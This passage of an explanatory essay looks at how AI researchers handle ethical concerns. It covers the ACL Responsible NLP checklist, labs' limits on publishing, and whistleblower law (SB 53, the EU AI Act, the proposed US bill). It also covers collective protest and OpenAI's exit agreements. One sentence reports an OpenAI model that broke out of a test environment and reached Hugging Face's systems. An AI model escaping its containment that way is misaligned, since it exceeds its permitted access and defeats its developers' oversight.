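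In 2025 EMNLP published the Responsible NLP checklists of its accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about experiments and data than to questions about risks or the treatment of human participants.

In the main track, about 45% of the 2,074 "no" answers that required an explanation had none, or had one of ten words or fewer. In 15.5% of the checklists, at least one answer contradicted another. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any data or software, then said they had documented it. The study's abstract puts the share of checklists with contradictions at 6%, without explaining the difference. Authors left the explanation blank in 17.1% of "no" answers about whether they had discussed risks, compared with 3.1% of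 those about AI assistants.

These results suggest that many authors fill in the form carelessly, though some of the study's conclusions are overstated. Jinnath and Zhao say that 53% of authors dismissed the risks or social effects of their work. That figure appears to combine "no" with "not applicable", since they count only 223 "no" answers to the question about risks, or about 12% of main-track papers. The question is also about whether authors discussed risks, so a "no" doesn't mean they believe there are none. Word counts are a poor measure of quality too. The study's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example explanation, but it would count as inadequate because it has only eight words.

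A "yes" answer may be no better, since some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but anyone who knows about the pattern has a reason to answer "yes".

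The EMNLP study examined one set of finished forms, so it shows how authors reported what they had done, but not whether their research or wording had changed. A researcher could redesign an experiment to protect people's privacy and still fill in the form badly, or fill it in perfectly without having done anything.

### When a company would rather not publish

Conference rules affect only research that is submitted to a conference. A company may press its researchers to keep results private. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020, for example, began when managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it.

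In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. The company had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. Former staff said the company was most reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or that made its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. One said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation.

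Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it still released hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes spared people from working on papers that would never get approval. The same person denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave other companies time to fix a flaw before describing the flaw publicly.

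Some secrecy is good for society. A detailed recipe for defeating a model's safeguards could help criminals, and sharing every technical advance could speed up the race between labs. Withholding evidence that a product is less safe than its rivals is harder to defend, because customers and regulators need that information. The same approval process can block both kinds of paper, and outsiders can't tell which kind it blocks more often because they never see the blocked papers.

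Limits on publishing also affect careers. The Financial Times reported that some staff left Google DeepMind partly because of the new process. A researcher with no recent papers has less to show another employer, and so depends more on the lab's own performance reviews. If those reviews ignore social impact, the researcher can no longer make up for it by earning a reputation outside the lab.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about research on the economy. In 2023 its staff co-wrote a widely cited study of which jobs language models might affect. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as lost jobs. At least two members of the economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team felt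 a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesman said OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and expanded its economic research, including work on where AI might cause disruption. A larger team could publish more papers and still hold back the least welcome ones.

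Selective publication can mislead even when every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company completes ten studies, and five find that AI helps workers while five find that it harms them. If the company publishes all the favourable studies and only one unfavourable one, five of the six published studies will show benefits. Medicine has had the same problem with drug trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. An AI lab could announce its studies of social impact before it knew the results, so that outsiders could ask about any that never appeared.

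### Options for conferences, funders and employers

Required statements take little effort and get some people to think about harm, but there is little evidence that they change research. Jinnath and Zhao recommend closer scrutiny of answers about risk and a minimum word count for explanations, though the minimum would probably lead researchers to write longer excuses. Conferences might learn more by asking authors to name one decision they changed because of a possible harm, and letting them answer "none" without penalty.

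Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors who resubmit a paper should disclose any earlier ethics flag in confidence and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern. This would stop authors from escaping a valid criticism by changing conferences, although those with an unfair flag would have to keep answering it. NeurIPS runs randomised experiments on its review process every year, so it could try disclosure with a random half of resubmitted papers and check whether those authors were more likely to change their methods than the others.

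When ethics review happens before a project starts, researchers can still change their plans easily. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require an ethics submission before the full paper, but the workload would be large. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to handle up to five papers, so giving every 2025 submission one early review would have taken more than 4,300 reviewers.

Funders have fewer projects to examine, and they can withhold money. *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University withheld grants for AI research until a panel had finished reviewing each project. Applicants had to describe their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design. These changes are self-reported and some may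 have been small, but they were to the design of the research rather than to the wording of a paper. A lab could similarly review projects before it allocates computing power to them.

Conferences use awards and special tracks to reward good work rather than enforce rules. In 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave a social impact award to *Having Beer after Prayer?*, which found that language models favoured Western names and foods even in Arabic text. But only a few papers win such awards each year, so most researchers can't plan a career around them.

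Conference tracks can reach more people, depending on what they reward. *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) introduced a "Use-Inspired" category for work designed around a real application, often with help from experts in that field. Reviewers use the same form as for other papers but interpret its criteria differently. This may help someone who spends months with nurses before designing a hospital tool. It does less for someone who shows that a hospital shouldn't use the tool. That person could try the category for negative results, but NeurIPS sets a higher bar there for significance and originality. A separate track for position papers, which argue for a view, accepted only 40 papers in its first year, about 8% of those it considered.

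Credit in hiring would address the career pressure directly. Hecht's group wanted employers to penalise people who repeatedly choose harmful projects, but employers would disagree about which projects are harmful. Some would object to any military research, others to research that slows military progress. Employers could more easily give credit for careful work, whatever the subject. As with promotions, a committee could ask candidates for an example of such work and check it with colleagues. It could also consider only each candidate's three best papers, so that someone who had written three careful papers would not be at a disadvantage against someone who had written twelve.

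## Whether employees can act on their moral judgement

A developer who concludes that a current project is harmful can tell a manager, use a formal channel, refuse the task, organise with colleagues, go to a regulator or the press, or resign. Better hiring criteria do little for a developer in this position, though they may help a careful researcher get their next job.

A hypothetical engineer at an AI lab in San Francisco finds that the company's companion chatbot keeps lonely people talking by making them feel guilty when they try to end a conversation. The feature increases use and, as far as she can tell, breaks no law.

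In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what people in roughly her position do. They surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). One respondent had worked on software that recorded what people typed into a sign-up form before they submitted it. Another had helped monitor how well grocery workers stayed on task.

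Concerns were harder to resolve when they questioned more of what the company was trying to do. An engineer who reported a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an immediate investigation, which found a data entry error. An engineer at a payday lender who objected to the whole business said, "It’s not really a concern you can raise."

The researchers recruited people who already had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time. Staff at AI labs are usually better paid and can find another job more easily, but they also have more shares to lose.

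### Telling a manager

Talking to a manager is the least risky way to object, but it can still put an employee's job at risk. One of Widder's interviewees had to round off the map coordinates of houses in a way that would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" in borderline cases. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he quit.

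Another engineer's boss wanted an app to track employees' locations on their personal phones. The engineer proposed switching the tracking off whenever employees left the work site. His boss agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

Employees had more success raising concerns when those concerns suited the company's interests. A researcher who feared that a facial identification system would aid surveillance told his managers that the team was too small to build it. The managers agreed to build an easier system, which only checks whether two photographs show the same person. The engineer with the chatbot could similarly warn of bad publicity.

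Her legal position is weak. Most American employees work at will, which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The employment lawyer Kyle Smith (2026) explains that California's main whistleblower law bars employers from retaliating against employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, or who refuse to do something illegal. This protects an employee who tells a manager about suspected lawbreaking, but not one who says that a lawful product exploits lonely people.

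### Using a formal channel

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives more protection to some staff at companies that train the most powerful models. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53. A company would violate SB 53 by misleading the public about catastrophic risks or failing to report a serious safety incident.

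Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The risk must be that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
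- Carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.
- Escape the control of its developer or user.

These employees can go to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The company has to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and tell its board about reports and responses every quarter.

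SB 53's protections have several gaps. LawAI notes that nobody yet knows whether "responsible for" covers every engineer who works on information security or only a small safety team. The law excludes contractors, although labs often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. Employees can use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch and is then identified could therefore be fired and have no claim under SB 53.

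The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large lab. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

That rule matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who suspect retaliation may keep quiet even if they are mistaken. Most child-safety concerns would also fall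 outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

### Refusing the task

Refusing work puts more pressure on a manager than complaining about it, because the manager can ignore a complaint but has to find someone else to do the work. Some of the engineers in Widder's study refused openly and succeeded. One refused to do a rushed update to hospital software because he feared it would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

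Others asked for a different project, which was easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other work. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Such a policy lets employees avoid work they object to but doesn't stop the project.

Some employees refused secretly. An engineer who had to build a system for evading spam filters deliberately built a bad one. Such sabotage may prevent harm, but it deceives colleagues and gives managers no reason to reconsider. In safety-critical software, it could also hurt someone.

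California law protects employees who refuse a task only if the task would be illegal. If the engineer in San Francisco refuses to work on the guilt feature, her employer can treat this as ordinary insubordination.

### Joining colleagues

A company can replace one engineer more easily than a whole team. Suppose a lab would drop a project if 30 of the 100 people able to do the work refused. Suppose also that 40 of them would refuse if they knew at least 29 others would too, and that nobody would refuse otherwise. If nobody knows what the others intend, all 100 keep working. If an organiser confidentially collects promises to refuse and announces them only after reaching 30, the lab drops the project.

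The best-known successful employee protest was against Project Maven, Google's contract with the Pentagon to analyze drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

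Employees fared worse in later protests at Google. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted the workplace. The firings were partly a response to the method of protest, since a sit-in occupies offices in a way that a letter does not.

After the Pentagon pressured Anthropic over its limits on military use, the researcher Alex Turner tried to stop Google from accepting a Pentagon AI deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but the company signed the deal. This is Turner's account, and Google's leaders might describe their reasons differently.

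In July 2026, about a thousand people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter to the US government instead of petitioning a single employer (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They urged the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The letter had no legal force. In October, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that researchers still wanted a bigger say on safety.

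American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It excludes supervisors, and it may not cover a protest about who buys a product or how it affects users. California also forbids employers from controlling employees' political activity by threatening to fire them, so people there who sign a letter to the government have somewhat more protection than people who refuse to work.

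Few of the engineers in Widder's study had tried collective action. One interviewee had attempted to organise a union, but was "doing that alone".

### Going to a regulator or the press

An employee who has failed to persuade the company may want a regulator to investigate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine general-purpose models, require changes and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

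On the same date, people who report violations of the EU's AI Act gained protection under the EU's general whistleblower directive, which Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies to them. The AI Office also runs a confidential reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office will acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally describe its follow-up within three months.

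The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late August, supporters were still pressing Congress to adopt and strengthen them.

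| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed |
| People | Employees, with wider protection for some safety staff | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version |
| Subjects | Violations of law and catastrophic risks | Violations of EU law | Violations and "substantial and specific" dangers to the public |
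| Outside channels | Attorney general and federal authorities | AI Office and national authorities | Federal authorities and Congress |

The EU protects only people whose contracts come under EU law, as the whistleblower support group AIWI points out. An engineer in San Francisco can report through the AI Office's tool but can't rely on the directive for protection if her employer finds out. Protection may also vary within the EU because some member states may be slow to implement the change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

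The American bill would cover more dangers than SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because the risk was not clearly illegal. Under the bill, the employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

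The engineer whose chatbot makes lonely people feel guilty would still struggle to get protection. The feature is unlikely to kill 50 people in a single incident, and a court might not consider it a specific danger to public health. In Paris she would have a better case, since the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. In California she would have to argue that the feature breaks consumer protection law. A bill announced in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. But social harms such as replacing workers or making users more dependent on a product are often lawful, so they would probably remain outside all these rules.

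Going to the press is riskier. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among its protected channels, so an employee who gives them confidential documents may face dismissal and a lawsuit. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

### Resigning and the exit agreement

Any employee can resign, but contracts affect how much money they lose by resigning and what they can say afterwards. Labs give much of their staff's pay in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose the engineer received $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million.

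A confidentiality clause bars an employee from revealing the company's secrets, such as internal test results, while a non-disparagement clause bars her from criticising the company, even if she uses only public information.

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

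OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He admitted that its exit documents had contained such a provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later Vox published company documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature, which Business Insider said cast doubt on his claim that he didn't know. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read the relevant clause, but it makes not knowing a poor excuse.

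On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company changed its policy within a week of the first article. By then at least one employee, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested shares.

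In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
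- To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- To let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. SB 53 later wrote part of the second commitment into law by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But those reports go to the company, not to an independent organisation.

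Releasing people from such agreements can matter long after they leave. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). One accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices. Under a lifelong ban on criticism, that former employee might have lost his shares for making the accusation.

Money and immigration status affected many decisions in Widder's study. One engineer could leave his job because he had inherited money from his father's life insurance. Another said that Indians on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay to an employer, often have to accept whatever job is available. Such workers usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Raising concerns also harmed people's health. One engineer threw up in the car park before work because of what his employer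 was asking him to do.

In Widder's study, resignation sometimes stopped a project, when the engineer was hard to replace or a client lost confidence. In other cases, the company hired someone else. One man who had turned down a contract later thought he might have done more good by accepting it and doing the work badly.

AI researchers continue to leave over military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind over its current military contracts, as Sam Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The BBC spoke to several other tech workers about the dispute, some of whom had recently resigned, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Turner left after Google had signed the Pentagon deal, so his resignation could draw attention to the contract but not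 prevent it. These departures may also leave fewer people inside to object, as happens when conscientious financial advisers leave firms with a record of misconduct.

### Employers' reasons for limits

Employers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Leaks about security flaws or ways around a model's safeguards could help criminals. Internal documents may contain users' private conversations. Rivals could copy research that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. People may also discuss a product's faults less openly if they expect their remarks to appear in the press.

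The Right to Warn signatories accept much of this. They agree that staff should protect trade secrets, avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and use an adequate anonymous process first if one exists. These reasons support confidentiality clauses, but they don't justify a lifelong ban on criticism based on public facts.

Companies also have reasons to limit employees' freedom to refuse work. Employees disagree about what is harmful, and a lab would struggle to plan its work if each of them had a veto. One engineer might refuse to help the military, and another to build safeguards that keep a model from helping it. When someone declines work, colleagues have to do it, and customers need to know that a supplier will keep its promises. Engineers also have no public mandate, yet a small group with rare skills could impose its politics on everyone who uses the product.

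These reasons are weaker when an employee asks only to work on something else. American law lets many health workers decline to take part in abortions, and a lab could offer similar exemptions for a published list of uses, such as weapons or surveillance. The lab could require notice so that managers have time to find a replacement, and forbid managers from giving employees worse reviews for asking. If the list included products that exploit loneliness, the engineer in San Francisco could stop working on the chatbot without losing her shares, though a colleague could still finish the feature.
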